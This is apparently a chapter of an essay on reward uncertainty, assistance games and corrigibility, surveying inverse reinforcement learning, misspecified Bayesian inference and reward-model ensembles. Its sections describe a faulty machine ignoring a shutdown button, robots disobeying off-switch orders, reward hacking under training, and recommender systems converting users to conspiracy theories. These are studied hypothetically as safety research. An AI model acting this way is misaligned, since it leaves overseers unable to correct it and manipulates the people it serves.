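A machine can sometimes do exactly the right thing without resolving its uncertainty. Russell (2019) illustrates this in *Human Compatible* with a game about paperclips and staples, and his slides for the Future of Life Institute (2019) give the numbers. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The true θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. The robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

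A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot would infer that θ was below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. A human who thought ahead would make one of each, to signal that the two are about equally valuable. The robot would then make 50 of each, worth 50.

If both play this way, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth as much as 51 of each, or 92(1 − θ) = 51. The robot therefore learns only that θ is somewhere in this range. But making 50 of each is its best move for every value in the range, so learning that θ is exactly 0.49 would not improve its choice.

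This kind of doubt doesn't escape the dilemma, because no answer would change what the robot does. But it does support Shah's view that a machine can stop learning early without harm, provided the true value is in the range the machine has settled on.

### Doubt that the next environment resolves

The owner who loves drinking coffee and the owner who loves grinding it behave the same way only while they make it themselves. Suppose a new robot can have coffee ready when the owner comes downstairs. Before the robot, the owner could never get coffee without grinding beans, so their earlier behaviour doesn't show how much they value coffee they didn't have to grind. Say it is worth 1 to the drinker and 0 to the grinder.

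If the robot considers the two equally likely, making the coffee has an expected value of 0.5. Leaving the owner to make it is worth 0.9 in either case. If asking is free and the owner answers correctly, asking first is worth (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. The robot therefore gains 0.05 by asking, even if it has watched a thousand mornings in the old kitchen.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* how reward functions that explain the same behaviour may lead to different policies in a new setting, so a machine without more information needs a rule for choosing a policy. A machine that has settled on one candidate reward function could go badly wrong. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of an action's results change in the new environment, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any expected value. If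 the bakery starts putting more almond croissants in its surprise bags, the machine can't tell from past purchases what a bag is now worth. The theorem requires that the reward can depend on the result of an action, as well as on the state and the action.

New environments also provide new evidence. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study people who choose with a known amount of randomness, λ. In one environment, the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour are exactly those of the form

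f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, T gives the probabilities of the next state, and v can be any function of the state. So the person's behaviour leaves one number undetermined for each state. In a kitchen with 50 states and four actions, a reward function has 200 numbers, and perfect knowledge of the owner's behaviour would fix only 150 of them.

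Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward function in a second, sufficiently different environment removes this freedom, except for a constant added to every reward, which affects no decision. A different discount factor can be enough. Behaviour in one environment depends on both the immediate reward for an action and the value of what comes next, and changing what comes next makes it possible to separate the two.

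Amin and Singh show how quickly this can work if the observer designs the environments. Their method first finds the best and worst states through a knockout tournament in which the person chooses between pairs. The person then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the odds are adjusted until the person is nearly indifferent. Because each environment can test many states at once, about 27 environments would be enough to learn the rewards of 1,000 states to within 1 percent of the full range.

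Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also simulated an observer who could only move the walls of a maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best estimates from a single maze were off by more than 5 on at least one square. Choosing further mazes for how much they would reveal was an effective way to identify the rewards.

This kind of doubt lasts through any amount of observation in one environment, so the machine still has a reason to ask in the next. But it only postpones the dilemma. If the reward function is fixed and covers a fixed list of states, observing a modest number of different environments will remove the doubt and the reason to ask. How long that takes depends on how often the machine encounters something new.

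The machine can also get evidence sooner by experimenting. A household robot could hide the coffee grinder for a day to see whether the owner is annoyed, much as Yudkowsky's machine resists shutdown and continues to learn. If the machine expects the environment to change, it has a reason to keep the owner available to answer questions, but this alone doesn't give it a reason to let the owner switch it off.

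### If there is no true reward

All of these results assume that a true reward function exists. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no such function exists for human values as a whole. The argument draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward function ranks all outcomes on one scale. If Berlin is right, any such ranking must weight these values arbitrarily or leave some out. Spizzirri writes that "there is no right weighting to know", and objects to assistance games because they assume from the start that the human has a utility function.

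A Bayesian machine can become confident about a person's reward function even when no true one exists. Suppose an owner chooses each Sunday between visiting a relative and volunteering at a shelter, finds neither choice better, and does each about half the time. A robot that explains every choice by one reward function plus random error will conclude that the two are almost equally valuable. After 400 Sundays, its estimate of how often the owner visits the relative has a standard deviation of only 0.025. The robot will also expect a small bonus, such as a free bus ticket, to make one option better than the other. But if the owner can't compare the two on one scale, adding the ticket may still leave neither option better.

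Berlin's view is influential but contested, and it matters more for some decisions than others. Someone who has no complete ranking of liberty and equality can still firmly prefer coffee to tea, or any ordinary day to a disaster, and a machine can learn such preferences in the usual way.

For the harder cases, designers could let a machine keep several objectives without fixing their weights. Spizzirri answers that the machine must still choose when it acts. It can use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or leave each such decision to a human, which Spizzirri thinks would not work at scale. Leaving the decision to a human would at least give the machine a reason to defer that evidence can't remove. The owner would decide how to spend Sunday because the decision is theirs, even though they have no hidden number for the robot to discover. A machine that only maximises expected reward does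 not have this reason to defer, even when it is uncertain about the reward.

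## High confidence in a wrong reward

The machine that built housing on a burial ground had a prior that left out what people wanted. Bayesian updating on such a prior concentrates probability on whichever of the included hypotheses best predicts people's behaviour, and confidence in that hypothesis can grow as quickly as if it were true.

### The least bad hypothesis

Suppose the kitchen robot's owner would most like hot chocolate, but there is never any in the house. The owner has no strong view on the alternatives, and over 30 mornings makes coffee 18 times and tea 12 times. The robot's prior allows only two kinds of owner, a coffee lover who makes coffee nine times in ten and a tea lover who makes tea nine times in ten. Each coffee morning multiplies the odds that the owner is a coffee lover by 9, and each tea morning divides them by 9. If the odds start even, the six extra coffee mornings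 bring them to 9⁶, or about 530,000 to 1.

Both hypotheses fit the data badly. If the robot's coffee hypothesis were true, the person would make tea on 12 or more of 30 mornings in only about one month out of 65,000. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so the poor fit of both doesn't lower the robot's confidence in the better one. The robot becomes almost certain that the person prefers coffee and never suggests buying cocoa.

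The statistician Robert Berk published the general result in 1966, and *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk as the first to study what happens to a posterior in this situation. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) gives a compact version for observations with finitely many possible values. If π\* is the true distribution of the observations, belief concentrates on the hypotheses π in the support that minimise the relative entropy

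D(π\* ‖ π) = Σ π\*(x) log[π\*(x) / π(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. For the owner who makes coffee 60 percent of the time, this distance is 0.31 for the coffee lover and 0.75 for the tea lover, using natural logarithms. The logarithm of the odds grows by the difference, 0.44 per morning on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.55 each time.

Even a tie between two wrong hypotheses doesn't produce lasting doubt. If the owner chooses each drink half the time, one drink will typically be ahead by about 8 choices after 100 mornings, which multiplies the odds in its favor by 9⁸, or about 43 million. The robot will be almost certain of whichever drink is ahead, and some months later it may be almost certain of the other.

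*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to very large families of hypotheses. The extension requires the prior to give enough probability to the area around the closest hypothesis, and it limits how complex the family can be. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) shows that some conditions like these are necessary, giving two examples in which the result fails even though the closest hypothesis is in the prior's support.

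Misspecification can also be harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who fits a curve to noisy measurements can find the right curve despite wrongly assuming that the noise is normally distributed. The false assumption concerns the noise, which the Bayesian isn't trying to estimate.

### Thirty mornings that are worth ten

The robot that saw oat milk 30 mornings in a row counted each morning as separate evidence. Suppose that after the tenth morning the owner ticked the wrong box in a shopping app, and only oat milk arrived for the next 20 days. Those 20 mornings result from one mistake and carry no information about the owner's taste. The robot reports odds of about a million to one, but counting only the first ten mornings would make them close to even, at 1.02 to 1.

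The mistake also distorts Δ, the incentive to defer. If the preferred milk is worth 1 and the other −1, the robot estimates Δ at about 0.0000009, while the correct value is about 0.49. To avoid even a trivial interruption, the robot will stop asking its owner, although asking would be very useful.

The robot was wrong about which options its owner had. Researchers call this choice-set misspecification. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work showing that it can be catastrophic.

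A small change to the robot's model would have prevented the false confidence, but the designer would have had to think of the possible mistake. Suppose the robot had given a 1 percent probability to a single mistake fixing the choice of carton from the eleventh morning on, with oat and cow's milk equally likely. Under the cow's-milk hypothesis, 20 independent mornings of oat milk have a probability of about 3 in 10 billion, but a single lasting mistake in favour of oat milk has a probability of 1 in 200. The robot would therefore treat the mistake as a serious explanation despite its low initial probability, and its final odds would be about 1.08 to 1.

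### Wrong models of human behaviour

People's mistakes are often more complicated than ticking the wrong box. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working on it has a reward of −1, finishing it brings a reward of R, and finishing later is slightly worse. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never. Alice puts it off until the last day, as people often do with things they care about.

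Steinhardt and Evans applied two Bayesian models to Alice's behaviour. One assumed that she chooses optimally apart from random noise. After she had relaxed for six days, it gave a very high probability that R was less than 1, meaning that she didn't care enough to do the work. When she finished on the ninth day, its estimate returned roughly to its starting value, because it now explained everything she had done as noise. The other model allowed that Alice might be a *hyperbolic discounter*, someone who gives extra weight to today's discomfort and so keeps planning to start tomorrow. It never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

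A machine using the first model might cancel the paper on the sixth day to free up Alice's time, and it would have little reason to ask her first.

Steinhardt and Evans give other examples in which the machine is wrong about what a person knows. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may seem to want a walk, and someone who keeps forgetting a password may seem to enjoy resetting it.

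How close to correct does the model of the human need to be? Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, looked for a guarantee that a small error in the model leads to a small error in the reward. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the functions rank all policies in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. For the standard models of human choice, they proved the following:

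- Two reward functions almost as far apart as possible can produce almost identical behaviour, if the person chooses with some randomness. A tiny error in the observed behaviour can therefore lead to a huge error in the reward.
- If the machine is wrong about the person's discount factor by any amount, however small, nothing guarantees a distance below 0.5.
- The same is true if the machine is wrong about how likely each action is to lead to each result.
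- An error about how noisy the person's choices are does no harm, because it doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks policies.

A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose an owner is indifferent between an evening off, worth 1, and an evening of piano practice that pays off at a concert 300 days later. If the owner's daily discount factor is 0.99, the improvement at the concert must be worth about 20. A robot that assumes a factor of 0.98 would infer a value of about 430 and might sacrifice much of the owner's free time for the concert. Over longer delays, smaller errors have the same effect.

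The theorems cover the worst case, so they show that a guarantee is missing, not that typical errors are large. Skalse and Abate still conclude that researchers should use the method cautiously, since no model of human behaviour will ever be error-free.

### A sign error and a shutdown button

In these examples the machine misunderstands people. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) instead considers a programming mistake and asks whether a shutdown button would limit the damage.

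A human has a private parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The machine doesn't know θ, and the human recommends an action.

There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. The faulty machine assigns the risky action a value of 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. The human loses 50 in the 5 percent of cases in which the machine is faulty and θ is 1. This lowers the average result by 2.5, to about −1, even if the machine does as well as possible in all the other cases.

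Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty machine believes that carrying on is worth at least 2. It may learn the correct value of θ from the human's order, but no value of θ would make it stop. Its prior over θ is right, and it updates correctly. The error is in the formula that turns θ into a reward, and the machine is certain of that formula.

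Carey then tries several repairs.

| Change to the design | What the faulty machine does | Average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The machine must obey the button | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| It must obey, but can take a route on which the button doesn't work | Takes that route | Negative |
| It also earns a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a machine without the fault | 0 |
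| Shutting down earns as much as carrying on would, and the other route costs slightly more | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Shutting down earns as much as carrying on would, and the other route pays slightly more | Takes the other route | Negative |

The last two designs use *utility indifference*, a method that compensates a machine for what it loses by shutting down, so that it should neither seek nor avoid the button. In Carey's simple version, success depends on whether avoiding the button leaves the machine slightly worse or slightly better off. Carey considers a small gain just as realistic as a small loss, since the machine might find another use for the button's parts.

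The off-switch theorems don't cover these cases because they assume that the machine's posterior is correct. Carey says the example needs only trivial changes to show a wrong prior producing the same failures. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), a later review of methods for keeping humans in control, adds that this weakness undermines the purpose of corrective instructions, which is to correct important errors.

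People want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong. In Carey's first design with a button, a single wrong sign causes the harm and also removes the protection against it. This is a flaw even if any design would fail after a bad enough mistake by its programmers.

### Changing the rules of the off-switch game

A machine with no errors in its model may also stop accepting shutdown if the game changes slightly. Suppose the off-switch game lasts for 100 rounds and the robot can choose between two actions, A and B. It proposes A in the first round, and the human, who can only say yes or switch it off, switches it off. The robot learns that A is bad but still assigns equal probability to B being worth 1 or −1 in each round. If it ignores the order and proposes B, it has an even chance of earning 1 in each of the remaining 99 rounds, for an expected value of 49.5. Shutting down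 is worth 0, so it stays on.

Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves this problem. A human who wants B can say "wait" to reject A without switching the robot off. An order to switch off therefore means that B is bad too, so the robot has no reason to stay on.

The solution depends on the human using the answers correctly. Suppose the robot believes that someone who means "wait" says "off" by mistake 10 percent of the time. After an order to switch off, the probability that B is good is 1 in 11. With 99 rounds left, staying on to ask about B is worth up to 9, so the robot again ignores the order.

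A designer could program the robot to believe that the human never makes mistakes. The robot would then obey, but it would also take a mistaken approval as proof that a plan is good. People will mistakenly approve bad plans more often as the plans get more complicated.

This failure is much milder than the one in Carey's examples, where the faulty machine does what the human was trying to prevent. Here the robot disobeys the order to shut down, but it doesn't carry out the action that the human rejected. It waits and asks about something else.

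### When several reward models agree

People who train language models usually use a *reward model* and seldom calculate a posterior over reward functions. The reward model is a neural network that learns to score answers from people's comparisons of them. They then train the language model to get high scores, but it can do so by exploiting errors in the scoring, which is known as *reward hacking*. One way to represent doubt is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and treat differences between their scores as a warning, though this works only if the scores differ where the models are wrong.

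Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch, varying only the random starting point and the sample of text. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times with different random seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed when they were used to pick the best of many candidate answers. Given 16 summaries, two reward models from different copies ranked different ones first more than half the time.

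According to a larger reward model, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original system's summaries 85.3 percent of the time. Averaging five reward models built on the same copy raised this to 87.3 percent, and averaging five built on different copies raised it to 90 percent.

But the models also shared errors, and training amplified them. About 8 percent of answers in the human preference data for a chat assistant contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers did. People slightly preferred longer summaries, and training doubled the length of the summaries. When the reward models scored factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The members of each ensemble all scored these changes as improvements, so measuring disagreement between them did not reveal the errors.

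More recent work measures how much the errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority as correct. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

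where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would be right 99.99 percent of the time. In odds, that is 10 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1, which is the same kind of error the robot made with the oat milk.

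The judges in Kohli's test are no longer the strongest models, but the result was stable across prompts and tasks. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick which of two answers people prefer, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can't reveal a shared error. Suppose each of J judges gives an answer its true quality plus a shared error c and a separate error u, all independent of each other. Then

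variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Adding judges reduces the effect of their separate errors but not of an error they all share, and their disagreement doesn't reveal the shared error. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation based on the scores alone can distinguish these two cases. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence about quality, such as the result of a program that checks the answer to a maths problem.

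In one test, four judges provided about as much information as 1.5 independent judges would. In another, five judges together chose a correct answer to a school maths problem only 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge, and no method of weighting the judges clearly beat a plain average.

According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), training against the average of n reward models approaches the best possible result at a rate of 1/√n if the models have no bias in common. If they share a bias, training still converges, but on the biased average. In that case, adding reward models has the same effect as adding data under Berk's theorem, because it removes random error and makes the wrong answer more precise.

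In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve maths problems by maximising scores from several evaluators. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the scores kept rising. The same had happened with a single evaluator.

### Broader priors, richer models and tests of fit

Designers could try to prevent false confidence by using a very broad prior. Russell's charge that the critics assume a bad prior suggests this fix, which would help the robot whose owner wanted hot chocolate. Carey answers that reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible value functions is intractable, so real systems will use shortcuts, which must also be free of serious errors. A broad prior over rewards also doesn't correct errors in the model of human behaviour, and it may make them more harmful. The theorems of Skalse and Abate depend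 on pairs of very different reward functions that explain nearly the same behaviour, and a broader prior contains more such pairs. Skalse and Abate suggest that a narrower set of reward functions might avoid the problem, but such a set is more likely to leave out the true one.

Another reply is to include human irrationality in the prior. This worked for Alice, and a 1 percent allowance for a lasting mistake worked for the oat milk, but in both cases the designer included the right kind of mistake. If the designer tries to include every kind, any reward function fits any behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. The robot would then avoid false confidence by learning almost nothing. A realistic model has to include many biases and exclude many others, and the data can't fully determine which.

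A designer could also have the machine test whether its best hypothesis fits the data. This is probably the most useful of the three replies, because the posterior doesn't measure that fit. The test would catch the robot that settled on coffee, since 12 mornings of tea in 30 are extremely unlikely for a coffee lover. It would also catch the oat-milk error, since even for someone who prefers oat milk, 30 mornings without any cow's milk have a probability of about 5 in a million. Milli and colleagues proposed a similar check, in which a robot obeys its first orders and tests whether its model explains them.

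However, a wrong model can pass such a test. Carey imagines a human who always chooses the better of two actions, and a robot whose software treats both as one action. The robot always predicts correctly that the human will take "the action", so it passes the test, but it then performs the worse version every time. If the better version was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders and detect no error in its model.

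A test based on accuracy can also favour the wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but is slightly wrong about the details may do worse. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what happens on the last day. This requires some idea of the reward, but a rough one might be enough.

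### How much harm a small error does

These replies would reduce errors but not eliminate them, so it matters how harmful a small error is. Russell thought that a reward function that differed from the true one by 0.1 percent would still give people 99.9 percent of what they could have had, while Yudkowsky expected the result to be catastrophic. As *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* points out, even a machine that was 0.1 percent wrong would refuse to be switched off.

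Russell's claim holds under a condition that we can state exactly. Let U be the true utility function and V the machine's, and suppose they differ by at most ε for *every* outcome the machine could bring about. If b is the best outcome under U and m is the one the machine chooses, then

U(m) ≥ V(m) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because the machine prefers m to b. People therefore lose at most 2ε. If the best outcome is worth 1,000 and ε is 0.5, they get at least 999, or 99.9 percent.

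The guarantee disappears if the functions are close only for the outcomes that people have experienced. Suppose a household robot has the right function except that it ignores noise. In an ordinary week, worth 1,000 in total to its owner, noise changes the value by less than 1. But the robot may run power tools all night to finish a shelf sooner. If it values the early shelf at 2 and the owner values being able to sleep at 300, the error is now serious. The robot's search for high values of V leads it towards outcomes for which V is too high, even though it isn't trying to find them.

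Experiments with reward models support both views. The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues were wrong about length and lists, yet the summaries they chose still beat the original system's at least 85 percent of the time. This fits Russell's remark that people could do much better with a slightly wrong machine than on their own. But small errors in ordinary answers became large ones under training, and accuracy eventually fell in the maths experiment. The harm depended on both the size of the original error and how hard the system optimised.

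The experiments show the mechanism that Yudkowsky's prediction depends on, but they don't confirm the prediction, because it concerns machines that optimise far harder than any of these systems. To rely on Russell's guarantee, a designer would have to know how large the error is for outcomes nobody has seen yet, and records of past human behaviour alone can't establish that.

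## Uncertainty renewed by change and new situations

A robot that knew its owner's preferences perfectly in March may be wrong about them by November, because people change. Changing preferences, which Hadfield-Menell raised with Filan, can therefore keep a correct Bayesian reasoner uncertain. New situations have a similar effect, because they involve questions that the earlier evidence didn't cover. In both cases the uncertainty follows from correct reasoning, so designers can get it without distorting the robot's beliefs.

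### A preference that drifts

Suppose an action is worth Uₜ to the owner at time t, and this value changes slightly between one observation and the next. The robot sees only a noisy sign of it, yₜ:

Uₜ = Uₜ₋₁ + wₜ

yₜ = Uₜ + eₜ

The change wₜ and the noise eₜ follow bell curves with mean 0 and variances q and r. Let P be the variance of the robot's posterior. By the time of the next observation, drift has raised it to P + q. The observation then lowers it to a new value, P′, according to

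1/P′ = 1/(P + q) + 1/r.

The variance settles where these effects balance, so that P′ = P. Rearranging gives P² + qP − qr = 0, and therefore

P = [−q + √(q² + 4qr)] / 2.

With a drift variance of 0.01 and a noise variance of 1, P is about 0.095, a standard deviation of about 0.31. The robot's uncertainty never falls below that, however long it watches. If the owner's taste were fixed, the robot would reach the same level after about eleven observations, and its uncertainty would keep falling.

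This floor doesn't ensure a strong incentive to defer. For an action with an expected value of 1 and a perfectly rational human, Δ is only about 0.00005. If the human were wrong more than about once in 20,000 times, the robot would do better not to ask. A much larger Δ requires much faster drift.

| Typical change between observations | Drift variance | Posterior standard deviation | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
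| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.00005 |
| 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the owner's taste typically changes between observations by as much as the action is worth.

These figures are for an estimate fixed at 1, but the robot's estimate also drifts. Whenever it comes close to zero, Δ rises to about 0.12, even with the slowest drift in the table. If the owner goes away for 100 steps and the robot gets no new evidence, its standard deviation grows to about 1.05, and Δ for an action that still looks worth 1 rises to about 0.09. The robot should probably recheck its old conclusions when the owner returns.

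Sudden changes can give a robot more reason to ask than gradual ones. Suppose the owner of the robot whose odds double with each morning of oat milk has a 1 percent chance each night of switching preference to the other milk. The robot's probability for oat milk then never rises above about 0.99, even after years of nothing but oat milk. If the preferred milk is worth 1 and the other −1, Δ stays at about 0.01. This is about 200 times its value under gradual drift, although the action's expected value is nearly the same.

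The floor on the robot's uncertainty lasts only as long as the robot expects change. If the owner's taste stays the same for ten years, a robot that estimates the rate of change from data will lower its estimate, and the floor will fall too.

Drift in what people want also gives a machine more reason to keep watching them than to accept shutdown. The machine that manages the derelict land might learn that people can switch from wanting a wetland to wanting housing, which would give it a reason to keep studying them. But if it can easily track such changes, staying on is still worth about 95 and shutting down 60, whichever use people currently want.

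### People who are still learning what they like

People's choices can change even when the underlying reward is fixed, because people learn what they like by trying things. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell gives the example of someone from a society without tea or coffee, whose first choice between them reveals little about which they prefer.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation. A *multi-armed bandit* is a repeated choice among options, called arms, that give random rewards with unknown averages. In each round the human asks for an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and only the human sees the reward.

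If the human already knows each arm's average reward and asks for the best arm more often than any other, the robot can pull the most requested arm, and its total expected loss stays finite however long the game lasts. With a human who is still learning, the same strategy can fail forever. Suppose the owner knows what to expect from tea, tries coffee once and gets a bad cup. The owner asks for tea from then on, the robot makes it, and neither ever finds out that coffee is usually better. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of failure has a positive probability in some games. A robot that assumed the requests reflected a settled preference would also become more confident in its mistake with each request.

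The robot can solve this problem if the human most often requests the arm with the best average so far. It pulls every arm at scheduled times, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise pulls the most requested arm. Its average loss per round then goes to zero. In the scheduled rounds, however, the robot overrides the human's request. Asking would reveal little, because the human can't yet know what an untried arm is worth. Here the uncertainty is a reason for the robot to experiment on the human's behalf rather than defer.

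This doubt also fades. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1, and a person asks for the same arm after a 1 and a different arm after a 0. Someone who played this way alone would keep returning to bad arms forever. But each request reveals the last reward exactly, so a robot that helps this person can learn as fast and do as well as the best possible player who sees the rewards directly.

Some uncertainty about a person's preferences may remain because resolving it takes more effort than the answer is worth. Hadfield-Menell points out that working out what one wants takes time and mental effort, so even the best arrangement between a person and a machine might leave part of the person's utility function unidentified. The machine would have no reason to ask about that part.

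### Changing people instead of following them

A machine that serves changing preferences may be able to change them itself. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, study decision problems in which the reward parameter θ can change at every step, partly because of the machine's actions.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. At first Bob rates this at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he rates it at 100. Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. The first step adds −100 and each later step adds 100, so the total is positive from the third step onward, and the system will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

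Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences and a permanent change between them. A machine that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if it can achieve a higher average reward afterward than the best it can achieve without the change.

A robot can gain far more by influencing its owner's preferences than by learning them. In the example of gradual drift, knowing the owner's taste exactly would improve the robot's expected result by only 0.00005, while persuading the owner to value the action at 2 instead of 1 would improve it by 1. A machine with this ability could also influence whether people want to press the off switch, and their leaving it alone would then be poor evidence that all was well.

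Judging everything by the person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. In another example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now rates every step at −10. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same kind of machine would work to keep him one.

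Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. Their most cautious rule requires a policy to be no worse than doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that requirement.

They also argue that the mathematics may not determine which rule is right. If the same numbers described a child who dislikes reading at first and comes to love it, many people would welcome the influence. A machine could therefore predict someone's preferences perfectly at every age and still be unable to determine which ones to serve, even with further observation. But a machine with one of the eight rules built in would have no uncertainty about which preferences to serve, and so no reason to ask.

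### A reward written for one setting

Designers usually state a goal by writing a reward function and testing it in a particular setting. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the machine should treat this function as evidence about what the designer wants, and only for that setting.

In their example, a robot should reach a pot of gold quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests it on land with only dirt and grass, then deploys it somewhere with lava. The written reward, or *proxy*, has no penalty for lava because the designer never thought of it. A robot that takes the proxy literally may drive straight through the lava.

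*Inverse reward design* assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let w be the list of true weights on the features of the terrain, and w̃ the list in the proxy. Then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃).

Here φ̃ lists how much of each feature the robot would encounter in training if it followed the proxy, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true weights.

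Because the training environment has no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for every proxy the designer might have chosen. The true weight on lava therefore has no effect on the probability of the designer's choice, and the robot's posterior for that weight is the same as its prior. More tests without lava wouldn't change this, even if they made the robot almost certain about the weight on grass.

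This can be a strong reason to ask. Suppose a shortcut over lava has an expected value of 1, but the robot's belief about that value has a standard deviation of 10. If the designer knows what lava is worth, Δ is about 3.5, roughly 70,000 times as large as in the example of gradual drift.

When the robot can't ask questions, uncertainty about the reward has little effect on its behaviour by itself, because a robot that maximises expected reward just averages over the possible weights. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that in practice such a robot would behave much like one that took the proxy literally. So in their experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a sample of weights from the posterior and had the robot score each step of a route by the worst of them. This method needs a reference point, since adding a constant to one candidate reward can make it look worst everywhere. Comparing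 each route with typical behaviour in training worked best. The designer's choice of reference point also determines what the robot falls back on when it doesn't know what to do.

The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, it avoided lava reliably and did much better than one that took the proxy literally. In a harder version, it had only 50 raw measurements of each square, none of which marked lava. It still did well if the proxy was a direct function of those measurements. All the methods did worse if the proxy relied on a classifier trained only on the familiar kinds of terrain, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

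In another test, a robot had two sensors that had always agreed in training. On lava, one sensor indicated the target and the other indicated grass. A robot that took its reward function literally could head for the lava. A robot using inverse reward design was uncertain which sensor mattered, because training had not shown this, so it went to a target on which both agreed.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. The method also works only if the prior covers a reasonable approximation to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a later extension, similarly assumes that the true reward is in the space the machine considers.

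Once the designer answers, the robot is no longer uncertain about lava. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) speeds this up by having designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treating each one as an observation of the same true reward. If one of those environments contains lava, the robot learns about lava before deployment. The uncertainty lasts only if the robot keeps encountering features that matter and that no earlier environment contained.

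### Gaps in the contract

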